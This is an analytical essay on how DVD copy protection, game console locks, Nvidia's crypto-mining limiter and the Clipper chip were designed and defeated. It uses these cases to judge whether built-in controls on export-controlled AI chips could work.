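Their argument assumes that some users will always be able to get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy a work if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people to one another. If all three assumptions hold, protection that works on nearly every player makes little difference. One person who defeats it, or who gets hold of the film before it is protected, supplies a copy to everyone else, and the people who download it need no skill.

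The engineers argued that stronger protection may drive buyers away, because a customer can do less with a protected song than with an illicit copy. They thought a seller would probably earn more from unprotected songs and should compete with the darknet on price and convenience. But they also thought DRM would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups. Each group would then need its own expert to break the protection, so even a weak system would be "highly effective".

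Biddle and colleagues also used the term "break once, break everywhere" for the problem of one defeat working on many devices. They called a system weak if it had this problem, as CSS did, and strong if what an attacker learned from one device was of no use on the next. Designers expect individual devices to fail in either case, so a better measure of the design is how many others fail with them. Some later game consoles did better than DVD players on this measure and resisted attack for years.

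### Applying the argument to AI chips

The argument's central claim does not carry over to chips, because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a film. Someone who removes the control from a chip can supply it to another person only by handing over the chip itself. Also, while a failure in one DVD player among millions was enough to release a film, training a leading AI system typically takes more than 100,000 chips. Removing the controls from a small number of chips would therefore add little to what a country could do.

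But instructions and software can be copied as easily as films. Biddle and colleagues noted that the darknet distributes methods of defeating DRM as well as the content, and that the code behind DeCSS spread on websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. If modified software alone could defeat a chip's control, it could spread in the same way to every chip of that model.

Suppose a software defeat costs $10 million to develop and almost nothing to apply. That is about $4,200 a chip for 2,400 chips, the size of the Malaysian order described earlier, and about $34 a chip for 290,000. Both are far below the $26,000 or so that smugglers made on each chip in one reported deal. If a defeat instead took $30,000 of laboratory work on each chip, it would cost more than that margin however many chips there were. The $10 million and $30,000 figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has published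 reliable ones. But they suggest that the designer of a chip control should worry less about whether an expert can defeat it on one chip than about whether repeating the defeat on each additional chip takes as much work.

Someone who can bypass the controls on AI chips also has a reason for secrecy that Johansen did not have. Once a film has been copied, fixing the flaw cannot undo the copying, so the discoverer loses little by publishing the method. A chipmaker that learns of a flaw may be able to correct it with new firmware, so a smuggling network would probably prefer to keep its method secret. Secrecy would limit how far the method spread, but it would also make it harder for the chipmaker to discover that the control had failed.

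### What protection achieved after it was broken

The industry's reply to the darknet argument is that imperfect protection is enough if it makes casual copying inconvenient and gives manufacturers a reason to take a licence. There is little evidence that making casual copying inconvenient is enough. DVDs sold extremely well, and Biddle and colleagues, who expected DRM to fail against determined copiers, counted CSS as a great commercial success. But music CDs had also sold well without encryption, so strong DVD sales don't show that CSS was the cause. In the Corley case, Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to any piracy. That could mean that most customers were content to buy or rent films, or that films were still too large to download comfortably. Biddle and colleagues noted that a person had to be very determined or very short of money to download a film when a rental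 cost a few dollars.

There is better evidence that protection supports licensing. In August 2009, a federal court in San Francisco stopped RealNetworks, a software company with a CSS licence, from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. Free programs that copied DVDs had been available since DeCSS appeared ten years earlier, yet the studios could still keep the feature out of a mainstream commercial product. Manufacturers also kept licensing HDCP after 2010, and later versions are still in use. Known companies with assets and reputations stayed within the rules even though the technology no longer forced them to.

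This may be the most encouraging result for controls on AI chips, because most of the chips go to companies. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to corporations were less exposed to the darknet, since corporations mostly try to stay legal. An American cloud provider would have little reason to tamper with its chips, and much to lose if it were caught. But export controls are aimed at buyers who obtain chips through shell companies. Those buyers are unlikely to worry about a lawsuit in an American court, so the control itself would have to withstand their tampering.

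## Game consoles that run only approved software

Game consoles are the best evidence that a manufacturer can keep a lock working in a machine that someone else owns. A modern console runs only programs its manufacturer has approved, and nobody publicly reported thoroughly defeating this restriction on Microsoft's Xbox One until more than twelve years after its release. Console makers also have an advantage over film studios. Breaking one DVD player was enough to release a film to everyone, but a pirated game runs only on a console that will accept it, so everyone who wants to play it has to get round the lock on their own machine.

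### Why manufacturers lock consoles

The Atari 2600, released in 1977, ran any cartridge that fitted. Prado's *Breaking the console*, an engineer's history of console security, recounts how some of Atari's staff left to found Activision and sell games for Atari's machine. Atari could respond only with legal action. The American games market crashed in 1983, partly because of a glut of poor games, and Nintendo wanted more control over who could publish for its NES console. From 1985 it put a chip in the console that checked for a matching chip in each cartridge. The scheme depended on keeping the chips' workings secret, but a subsidiary of Atari soon discovered how they worked and made its own.

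Locks also protect the way manufacturers make money. Manufacturers sell modern consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the difference back on games, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a security conference report by the firmware company 3mdeb. A manufacturer therefore loses money on an owner who pirates games or never wanted them.

### Secure boot

Early consoles checked the cartridge or disc and then ran whatever was on it. The first Xbox, in 2001, was among the earliest major consoles to check the programs themselves. It used secure boot, in which each program checks the next one before starting it:

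1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. In a typical modern design, the chip also holds the manufacturer's public key.
2. This program reads the next one, called the bootloader, from storage. It calculates a hash of the bootloader, which is a short number that would come out differently if anyone had changed the code. It then uses the public key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash. If the signature is wrong, the console stops.
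3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way and starts it.
4. The operating system checks each game.

Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. It is meant to ensure that the system starts in a known, good state, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. The manufacturer keeps the private key that makes the signatures, so an owner who takes the console apart will find only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. A DVD player, by contrast, had to contain the secret it was protecting.

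A signature shows who approved a program, but not whether the program contains mistakes. If an approved game has a serious bug, an owner may be able to use the bug to run unapproved code after all the checks have passed. The manufacturer can fix the bug with an update, but the old version still has a valid signature, so the console must also refuse to go back to old versions. 3mdeb describes how the Xbox One does this with fuses, tiny parts of the chip that the console can change only once.

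The first program a console runs cannot be altered after manufacture. This protects it from the owner but also prevents the manufacturer from correcting it. In 2018, a year after Nintendo released the Switch, researchers disclosed a mistake in the start-up code of the console's chip. Nintendo could not fix the millions of consoles it had already sold and could correct the mistake only in a new version of the hardware.

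### Online services as a second control

Most console owners want to play against other people, buy games and download updates, all of which require the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer can refuse to serve consoles that have old firmware or that it detects have been modified. Owners who modify a PlayStation 4 lose access to the PlayStation Network, and Prado thinks that, for anyone who values online play, this loss outweighs the benefit of running unapproved software.

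This second control is strong because the owner has no physical access to the servers. It also gives owners a reason to install updates they might otherwise decline. In October 2026 Sony told PlayStation 5 owners to follow its instructions or lose online access, as GAMINGbible's *PS5 owners will lose access to PSN* (2026) reported. The following month it told them they would need the latest update to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*, the year's most anticipated game. An owner could still keep a modified console on old firmware, but only by giving up online play and, at least for a time, new games.

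### How long the locks held

| Console | On sale from | Major defeat made public | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | About a year |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | About four years |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 | About a year |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | Over twelve years |

On the first Xbox, the chain of trust relied on a secret in the console's hardware that Microsoft had not protected well enough. Andrew Huang, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recovered the secret and described his work in a 2002 memo. Bugs in several approved games later gave owners other ways to run unapproved software.

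In December 2010 a group of researchers called fail0verflow showed that an error in how Sony signed PlayStation 3 software exposed the company's private key. George Hotz, an American programmer, then published the key, which let anyone sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's. Sony sued Hotz and later settled. It could not easily replace the key, because the consoles it had sold were built to accept signatures made with it. The mathematics behind the signatures and the principle of secure boot were sound, but Sony's one error defeated the protection on every console.

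The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) describes a hack made public in March 2026 as the first to defeat its security. The hack affects only the original 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). Twelve years slightly overstates how long the security held, since researchers had published a weakness in one of the console's operating systems in 2024, according to Prado. But Microsoft had stopped making every version of the Xbox One by the end of 2020, so the security lasted as long as the company was selling the console.

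These figures partly reflect how much people wanted to break each console. Many hobbyists are more interested in running their own programs than in pirating games, and Microsoft gave them a legal way to run those programs with a developer mode on the Xbox One. A presentation from the University of Waterloo suggests this sort of compromise as a way to delay attacks. It also argues that a manufacturer doesn't need an unbreakable console, because a successful attack does less economic harm if it comes late or requires each owner to buy extra hardware.

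### Making an attack cost more than ten games

Microsoft security engineer Tony Chen explained the Xbox One's design in talks in 2019. In the summary of one talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) wrote that people had successfully modified "every single game console" since the first Atari to play pirated games. He said the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 were exceptions, having lasted nearly six years. This overstated the PlayStation 4's security, since hackers had by then released ways to run pirated games on consoles with older firmware.

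Like the designers of DVD protection, Chen's team had to treat the owner as the attacker. Security engineers had long thought that defending a device against its owner was hopeless. In *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation, Weston (2018) quotes an old rule that a computer is no longer yours once a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to it, and adds that Microsoft aspires to do better.

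The team assumed that an owner could tamper with anything outside the main processor, including the memory, the hard drive and every connection between them. Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD therefore designed the processor to treat everything it reads from those parts as untrusted. The features inside the processor are so small that altering them would cost far more than most people could justify. Each cryptographic key is available only during the stage of start-up that needs it, so a failure at a later stage doesn't reveal the earlier keys.

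The team also decided how much protection was enough. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. A player who would save less than that by pirating games has no financial reason to attack the console. Microsoft therefore did not need to defend against the most expensive attacks, such as those needing the laboratory equipment semiconductor companies use to analyse chips.

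The $600 has to be the cost for each console, including any parts and labour. As with DVDs, the cost of discovering an attack matters much less if everyone else can download the result. If every owner must open the console and risk ruining it, most will buy the games.

### The PlayStation 5 in 2026

The PlayStation 5's software restrictions have held up less well than the Xbox One's. Until recently, new jailbreaks, or ways of unlocking the console, appeared slowly and worked only on old firmware. Hawking (2026) reported in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* that, around the end of September 2026, hackers released one that worked on firmware from as recently as July. Players soon boasted online about pirating thousands of games.

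Sony responded with four updates in six weeks, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). It had also paid a $50,000 reward to a hacker who reported a flaw in September. The hacker had found the flaw with the help of AI, according to Olivier's *Il touche 50.000 $ pour une faille PS5* (2026). The reward annoyed people who run Linux on their PlayStation 5s, because they had hoped to keep doing so after *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out.

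Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants explain the faster pace but has no confirmation from the hackers. One flaw found with AI doesn't prove a trend. Still, finding firmware bugs is the kind of skilled, patient work that AI systems now do well, so how long the locks on older consoles lasted may be a poor guide to how long a new one would last. Manufacturers can use the same systems to look for flaws before they sell a machine. They would benefit most from checking the permanent start-up code, which they can't fix in machines already sold.

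Even now, most owners probably haven't modified their consoles. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) argues that the vast majority of players lack the time or patience and want the most convenient way to play. Nobody has published a count of modified consoles, but Sony has shipped more than 100 million PlayStation 5s, so even a small minority of owners could include many pirates.

### The PlayStation 3 as a cheap supercomputer

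People have also wanted consoles for their computing power. When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, it let owners install another operating system, usually Linux, alongside its own. Scientists realised that the console was a cheap way to get its unusually fast Cell processor, because Sony kept the price low in the hope of selling games.

The US Air Force did this on a large scale. In May 2008 it bought 336 consoles, put them on metal bread racks, installed Linux and linked them together. *Why Does the Air Force Want Thousands of PlayStations?* (2009), a news report, cites an Air Force document saying that a server with two Cell processors could cost up to $8,000, while two PlayStation 3s cost about $600. The server's processors were only about a third more powerful.

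The Air Force then built a larger machine, the Condor Cluster, which opened in December 2010. *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010), an Air Force news story, puts the number of consoles at 1,716. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), an Air Force announcement, lists 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors and 168 graphics processors. The cluster could do about 500 trillion calculations a second, which made it roughly the 35th fastest computer in the world. It cost $2 million. Its director said the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million, but added that his was suited to narrower tasks. One of its uses was running an early form of AI that could read a page of text with a fifth or more of the characters missing and fill them in.

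Sony had already withdrawn the feature that made the cluster possible by the time it opened. New consoles had lacked the feature since 2009, and in April 2010 a firmware update removed it from consoles that still had it. Sony said the update protected the console's security; a few months earlier, Hotz had announced that he had got past some of its defences. Owners who declined the update lost access to the PlayStation Network and could not play new games that required the update. The Air Force could keep running Linux on its existing consoles by not updating them, but it could no longer count on replacing the ones that broke.

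Many owners felt that Sony had taken back something they had paid for. Some brought a class action in California, which a trial judge dismissed in 2011 and an appeals court partly revived in 2014. Sony settled in 2018, eight years after the update, for $3.75 million, a trivial sum for the company. The threat of litigation may therefore do little to stop a manufacturer from tightening a lock after the sale. The case would give foreign buyers of AI chips reason to doubt a seller's promise that a built-in control would only ever be used in one way.

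Removing Linux may also have weakened the lock by giving skilled people a reason to attack it. The fail0verflow researchers argued this when they presented their findings. The PlayStation 3's signing key stayed secret for more than three years while the console supported Linux, then was exposed within nine months of the update that removed it. But Hotz had started working on the console before the update, and the researchers had an interest in blaming Sony, so the timing is only suggestive.

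The PlayStation 5 has again made consoles attractive as a source of cheap computing power. In October 2026 someone ran a Chinese AI model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, on an unlocked console. It produced about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. Parreno (2026), in *Jailbroken PS5s Can Run Their Own AI Models Now*, calls this a "genuine crisis" for Sony because data centres might buy consoles and never buy a game. That seems exaggerated, since one console running one modest model is a long way from a data centre. But Parreno is right that such buyers would have a stronger motive than most players to break the lock.

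### Consoles compared with AI chips in a data centre

Console locks have worked under favourable conditions. One company specified the chip, wrote the firmware, approved every game and ran the network, and most owners had little to gain by bypassing the locks.

Like a console maker, a company such as Nvidia designs its own chips and writes their firmware, so it can use secure boot to make sure that nobody has replaced the firmware. But it can't approve every program, because customers buy AI chips to run code they write themselves and change daily. The chain of trust would have to stop at the firmware. Any rule about what the customer may compute would then depend on the firmware recognising a forbidden use, which is much harder than checking a signature.

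A data centre also depends less on the manufacturer's network. A player cut off from the PlayStation Network loses much of what the console is for, whereas an AI chip can train a model without ever contacting its manufacturer. The owner would lose updates and technical support, but a government-backed operator could hire engineers to manage without them.

The financial motive is also far greater. Microsoft expected a typical player to save at most $600. The smuggler's margin of about $26,000 a chip is more than 40 times as much, and it comes to $62 million for an order of 2,400 chips. Sony's $50,000 reward for a flaw is less than the margin on two chips. A state that can't buy the chips legally might pay even more than a smuggler's customers, since it wants to use the computing power itself and doesn't need to resell the chips at a profit.

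Microsoft could assume that players wouldn't use a semiconductor laboratory, but a state with its own chip industry already has several. Console hackers also tend to publish their work because they want credit, so Sony learns what to fix. A state's engineers or a smuggling network would keep a flaw secret.

Some conditions favour a lock on AI chips. A laboratory trying to break it would have to repeat any physical work on thousands of chips, and could ruin some of them. The lock would also not need to last as long as the Xbox One's, because newer AI chips overtake older ones within a few years. A lock that held for five years would cover most of the period in which a chip was worth smuggling. The PlayStation 3's lock held for less than five years, even though most of the people attacking it were hobbyists.

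## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining in graphics cards

In 2021 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, began selling graphics cards that slowed down when their owners used them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Unlike a game console, which checks who approved a program before running it, these cards had to run any program and detect mining from the calculations. The limiter is therefore the closest precedent for an AI chip that restricts one kind of computation. The cards also shared their basic design, called Ampere, with Nvidia's AI chips of the time.

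### Why miners bought gamers' cards

Miners maintained Ethereum's record of payments. They competed to find a number that, combined with the latest payments, produced a hash below a set target, and the winner received new coins. The only way to find the number was to keep guessing, so a miner's income depended on how many guesses their computers made per second, called the hash rate. Each guess required reading scattered pieces of a large block of data. Ethereum's designers chose this method because it gave specialised mining chips little advantage over graphics cards, which have fast memory.

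In February 2021 a miner could earn about $15 a day from one RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card (Smith and Cutress, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, AnandTech, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and left few for gamers.

Nvidia had faced the same problem in 2017, when the price of Ethereum's coin rose from under $10 to nearly $800 in a year. According to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (SEC, 2022), senior managers wanted to profit from miners while protecting the supply for gamers. Nvidia introduced mining cards, but miners kept buying gaming cards too, and the company could not track which gaming cards went to miners. In 2022, without admitting or denying the regulator's findings, Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty for not telling investors how much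 mining had contributed to its gaming revenue.

### How the limiter worked

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021 in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a week before it released the RTX 3060, the first card to include it. The card's driver software would look for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining method and cut the hash rate by about half. In practice, the RTX 3060's hash rate fell from 40–45 million guesses a second to 20–25 million.

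Smith and Cutress doubted that a limit in the driver would last, because miners would need to defeat only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Nvidia replied that the driver worked together with the card's firmware and the chip itself. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes Nvidia's description of a "secure handshake" between the three. Nvidia published few details, but the handshake involved checking digital signatures on the firmware and the driver.

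The limit made mining less profitable without preventing it. An unrestricted RTX 3060 bought at the list price of $329 and earning about $5 a day would pay for itself in 66 days. At half that profit it would take 132 days, which might still tempt a miner who expected the boom to last. A higher coin price could also make up for the lost profit. Ethereum's price more than doubled between the announcement and mid-May 2021, so a restricted card could earn roughly what an unrestricted one had earned in February, if nothing else changed.

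### From the first card to the end of mining

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia itself undid the limit by releasing a test driver for developers that left out part of the limiter. Journalists found that the card could mine at full speed with this driver. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. The release did less damage than it might have because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

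A signature shows that software came from the manufacturer, but not that the manufacturer meant to release it. Nvidia signed the wrong file even though it had kept its signing key secret, unlike Sony, which had earlier lost control of the PlayStation 3 by exposing its key. Any maker of controlled AI chips would face the same risk with every firmware update, and would need a way to make chips reject an official release that turned out to be a mistake.

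In spring 2021 Nvidia restored the Ethereum mining limit on the RTX 3060 in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. It began shipping revised RTX 3060s in mid-May, and on 18 May it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Their firmware would not work with older drivers, according to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021).

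In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that the new cards' boxes would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label and that cards already sold would stay unchanged. Nvidia had little choice about the older cards, since their owners could keep the drivers they had. The label meant that buyers of the new cards knew about the restriction before they paid, unlike the first owners of printers with tracking dots.

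The revised limiter began to fail after about three months. In August 2021 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a program that let limited cards mine at about 70% of their full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia used a newer version of the limiter in two cards it introduced in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080.

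In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had stolen at least a terabyte of data. The group threatened to sell or publish files that included chip designs and drivers unless Nvidia removed the limiter, PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* reported. It soon also demanded that Nvidia publish its drivers' source code, according to PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*. In August 2023 a London jury found that two British teenagers had taken part in the attack, as Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023) reported.

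On 7 May 2022, about ten weeks after the theft, NiceHash announced that its software could restore full speed on most limited cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the next day. The timing alone doesn't show that NiceHash benefited from the stolen data. The limit on the two newest cards lasted slightly longer, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash then recovered 90% of their speed.

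A single miner had little reason to spend a year bypassing the limiter for a few dollars a day, but a software company could do the work once for all its users. The limiter therefore had the same weakness as DVD encryption, because one company's workaround reached thousands of cards by download.

The limiter lost its purpose four months later, in September 2022, when Ethereum completed the Merge. This change replaced mining with a system in which people deposit coins for the right to check payments.

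### The effect on prices and supply

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in late 2021 that cards with the mining limiter were the most effective way to address the shortage for gamers, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. But the company's own reports suggest it had no good way to know whether that was true. In May 2021, on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021), Kress said it was hard to determine how much of the demand came from miners. In February 2022, when nearly all the desktop Ampere gaming cards it shipped had the limiter, Nvidia still reported "limited visibility" into mining's effect on demand in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

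Some miners said the limiter had not put them off. HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners* concluded that it had made little difference. Notebookcheck reported that some miners were happy to buy limited cards once free software restored 70–75% of the cards' mining speed. These interviews are weak evidence because reporters were less likely to find people who had decided against buying a card or starting to mine.

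The timing of the fall in card prices suggests causes other than the limiter. Prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022, when the limiter was only partly defeated, and they kept falling after NiceHash defeated it almost completely. Slashdot's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* quotes a report that some cards were selling at or below the manufacturer's suggested price by May. If the limiter had been the main thing keeping miners away, its defeat should have pushed prices up.

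Ethereum's price is a better explanation. It fell from about $4,800 in November 2021 to around $1,000 in June 2022, and *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* (Gordon, 2022) described gamers' relief at the crash. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) found that resale prices of the most efficient mining cards tended to rise and fall with the coin's daily returns. TechPowerUp credits the crash and the Merge, not the limiter, with bringing prices back to normal. Some of the later improvement probably also came from increased production, since Nvidia had warned in May 2021 that it would be short of cards into the second half of that year.

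The limiter may still have moved some cards from miners to gamers in the summer of 2021, before NiceHash's first success, when mining was very profitable and cards were scarce. The crash then hid any remaining effect. In August 2022 Nvidia reported that quarterly gaming sales had dropped 33% to $2.04 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2022) quoted Kress as "unable to accurately quantify" how much of the drop was due to reduced mining.

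Nvidia sold the same models first without the limiter and then with it, which allows a kind of comparison that the banknote programme lacked. A difference in resale prices between the two versions would show how much miners disliked the limit. But it wouldn't show whether gamers got more cards overall, since miners could still buy an RTX 3090, which Nvidia left unlimited, or a card from AMD, which did not restrict mining.

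### Separate cards for miners

Nvidia launched the limiter alongside the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards that could not display graphics. Nvidia said the CMP cards used chips that did not meet the standard for gaming cards, so making them would not reduce the supply of cards for gamers.

Critics saw the two products as a way to divide the market. Smith and Cutress pointed out that Nvidia could charge miners whatever they would pay for a CMP without raising prices for gamers. Because a CMP has no video output, miners also couldn't resell it to gamers. Nvidia would therefore avoid a repeat of 2018, when mining collapsed and gamers bought fewer new cards because miners were selling their used ones.

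This view is persuasive, but Nvidia's concern for gamers may still have been real. Gamers were its long-term customers, and empty shelves threatened that business. Among readers of a Sophos blog, one applauded Nvidia, some who both played and mined called the limit unfair, and another asked whether it broke competition law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* raised concerns about the precedent of a manufacturer deliberately restricting a customer's hardware.

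Nvidia did not move most miners to CMPs, if that was its aim. It forecast CMP sales of $400 million for the quarter ending on 1 August 2021 but sold $266 million. Sales fell to $105 million and $24 million in the next two quarters. The year's total was $550 million, compared with $12.5 billion for gaming products. Miners had good reasons to prefer gaming cards. According to figures Smith and Cutress collected, the best CMP at launch used about 60% more electricity than an RTX 3080 for the same amount of mining, although they compared Nvidia's official ratings with a mining website's data, which may exaggerate the gap. A CMP would also be nearly worthless if mining ended.

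### Recognising a computation

A chip can identify a device with a yes-or-no check of a serial number or cryptographic key. Recognising a computation is harder because a processor receives only instructions to add, multiply and move data, and many programs use the same instructions. Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, said the difficulty was in knowing when the lock should be closed, not in "making a secure lock".

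Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect. Smith described its work as limited by memory speed and made up almost entirely of random reads, which set it apart from games and even from most other computing. The design that kept mining on graphics cards also made it recognisable. Miners could not disguise the calculation by changing it, because the whole network had to use the same method. Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other program on the RTX 3060.

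Even so, the limiter was designed to recognise only Ethereum mining, and Notebookcheck reported that many miners were already turning to other coins. Nvidia could have made it detect more kinds of mining, but it would then have been more likely to slow non-mining work that looked similar.

AI training would be much harder to single out than mining. It consists largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, but so do running a finished AI model and many scientific simulations. A developer can also rewrite the training program, because no network fixes the method as it does in mining. And a rule against training very large models depends on the total computation across thousands of chips, of which each chip performs only a small part. The work done on a single chip may be identical in a forbidden training run and in a smaller, permitted one.

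Small error rates would also matter in a busy data centre. Suppose it runs 10,000 jobs a day, one of them forbidden, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would then slow about 100 permitted jobs for every forbidden one it caught. The numbers are invented, but a similar imbalance is likely wherever most customers are honest.

Engineers have made more progress on slowing a computation than on recognising it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulates controls that cut a chip's speed on some AI tasks by up to 80%, but treats detection as a separate research problem. Metering, which counts operations whatever their purpose, would avoid some of the guesswork, but an assessment cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no working prototypes.

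### How far the precedent applies to AI controls

Nvidia built the limiter for commercial reasons and had been paid for every card a miner bought, so it lost little directly when miners defeated the limiter. It also needed the limiter only until Ethereum gave up mining, a change the network had planned for years. Nvidia therefore had little reason to invest in lasting security, and it added the limiter to several cards it had designed without one. Because this was a modest effort, the limiter's short life doesn't show the best that Nvidia could do.

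No law required the limit or prohibited mining, and NiceHash could advertise its software openly. A company that offered similar software for export-controlled AI chips would risk prosecution in the United States, although that risk would deter smugglers less than it would deter cloud providers.

The limiter also went into consumer cards costing a few hundred dollars, which shops sold to anonymous buyers. An AI chip costs far more, so its maker could afford more protection for each one and could keep better records of its customers. But Nvidia, which has since argued publicly against kill switches in its AI chips, would be building that protection for a government rather than for its own benefit. Unless the law set a standard and an outside party tested the chips against it, Nvidia might do only enough to keep its export licences.

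## Attempts to make built-in controls compulsory: the Clipper chip, the broadcast flag and 3D printers

Private companies chose to lock consoles and limit mining, and copier makers agreed to check for banknotes without a law requiring it. American governments have had less success when they pushed for controls. The federal government gave up on the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that police could tap, about three years after announcing it. A court struck down the broadcast flag, a rule for television receivers, less than two months before manufacturers had to comply. In 2026 New York and California passed laws to make 3D printers refuse to print gun parts, but neither law will bind anyone unless experts first find such printers feasible.

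### How the Clipper chip worked

In the early 1990s AT&T developed the TSD-3600, a device that encrypted telephone calls. According to a government memo in the archive of the privacy group EPIC (1993), the company was expected to have made 10,000 of them by 1 April 1993. Police had worried for years that criminals and terrorists would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. Those fears seemed to come true with AT&T's relatively cheap device, according to Gizmodo Australia's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023).

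The Clinton administration announced its answer, the Clipper chip, that same April. The chip would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a strong method that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret. The government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement it called key escrow. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds something valuable on terms that everyone involved can see. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), hardly anyone had applied the term "escrow" to cryptography before Clipper.

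The system worked in four steps:

1. The chip's programmers gave each chip its own permanent key. They split a copy of the key into two components and sent one to each of two agencies: NIST, which sets federal technical standards, and a division of the Treasury.
2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also transmitted a short block of data containing the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its own permanent key.
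4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could identify the chip from this data and ask both agencies for their components. Together these gave them the permanent key, which unlocked the temporary key and so the call.

NIST explained that each component was 80 bits long, the same length as the key, so one component alone gave no help in guessing the key. A corrupt official at one agency therefore could not listen to anyone's calls. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so the split offered much less protection against a government that wanted to misuse the system. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy, quotes a warning that Philip Zimmermann, the author of a popular free encryption program, gave the US Senate in 1996. He said that democracies sometimes elect very bad people and normally have ways to remove them, but that a government that could watch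 all its opponents "could very well be the last government we ever elect".

### Purchases and export licences instead of a mandate

The administration never required the public to use Clipper. In 1994 it adopted key escrow as a voluntary standard for the government's own sensitive but unclassified telephone calls, and it hoped to make the chip common partly through its buying power. To win AT&T's cooperation, the government agreed to buy large numbers of a new version of the phone that contained a Clipper chip.

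The other was export control. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. The administration promised easier licensing for products with key escrow. A manufacturer that wanted to sell one product at home and overseas would have a reason to choose Clipper, although it could still sell products with stronger privacy to Americans. The FBI wanted to go further and, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argued for banning cryptography that did not meet its standard.

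Industry and civil liberties groups objected at once. Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that critics mainly asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could undo, who would protect the database of keys, and why anyone should trust a secret method from the NSA. Companies also wondered why they should pay for special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. A programmed chip initially cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, while another copy of a program cost almost nothing.

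The hardest question to answer is why criminals would have used Clipper. Still, many criminals discuss their business on ordinary phones that they know police can tap, so some would presumably have used Clipper if every phone had included it. The plan therefore depended on honest people adopting Clipper as their normal choice, and they had little reason to do so.

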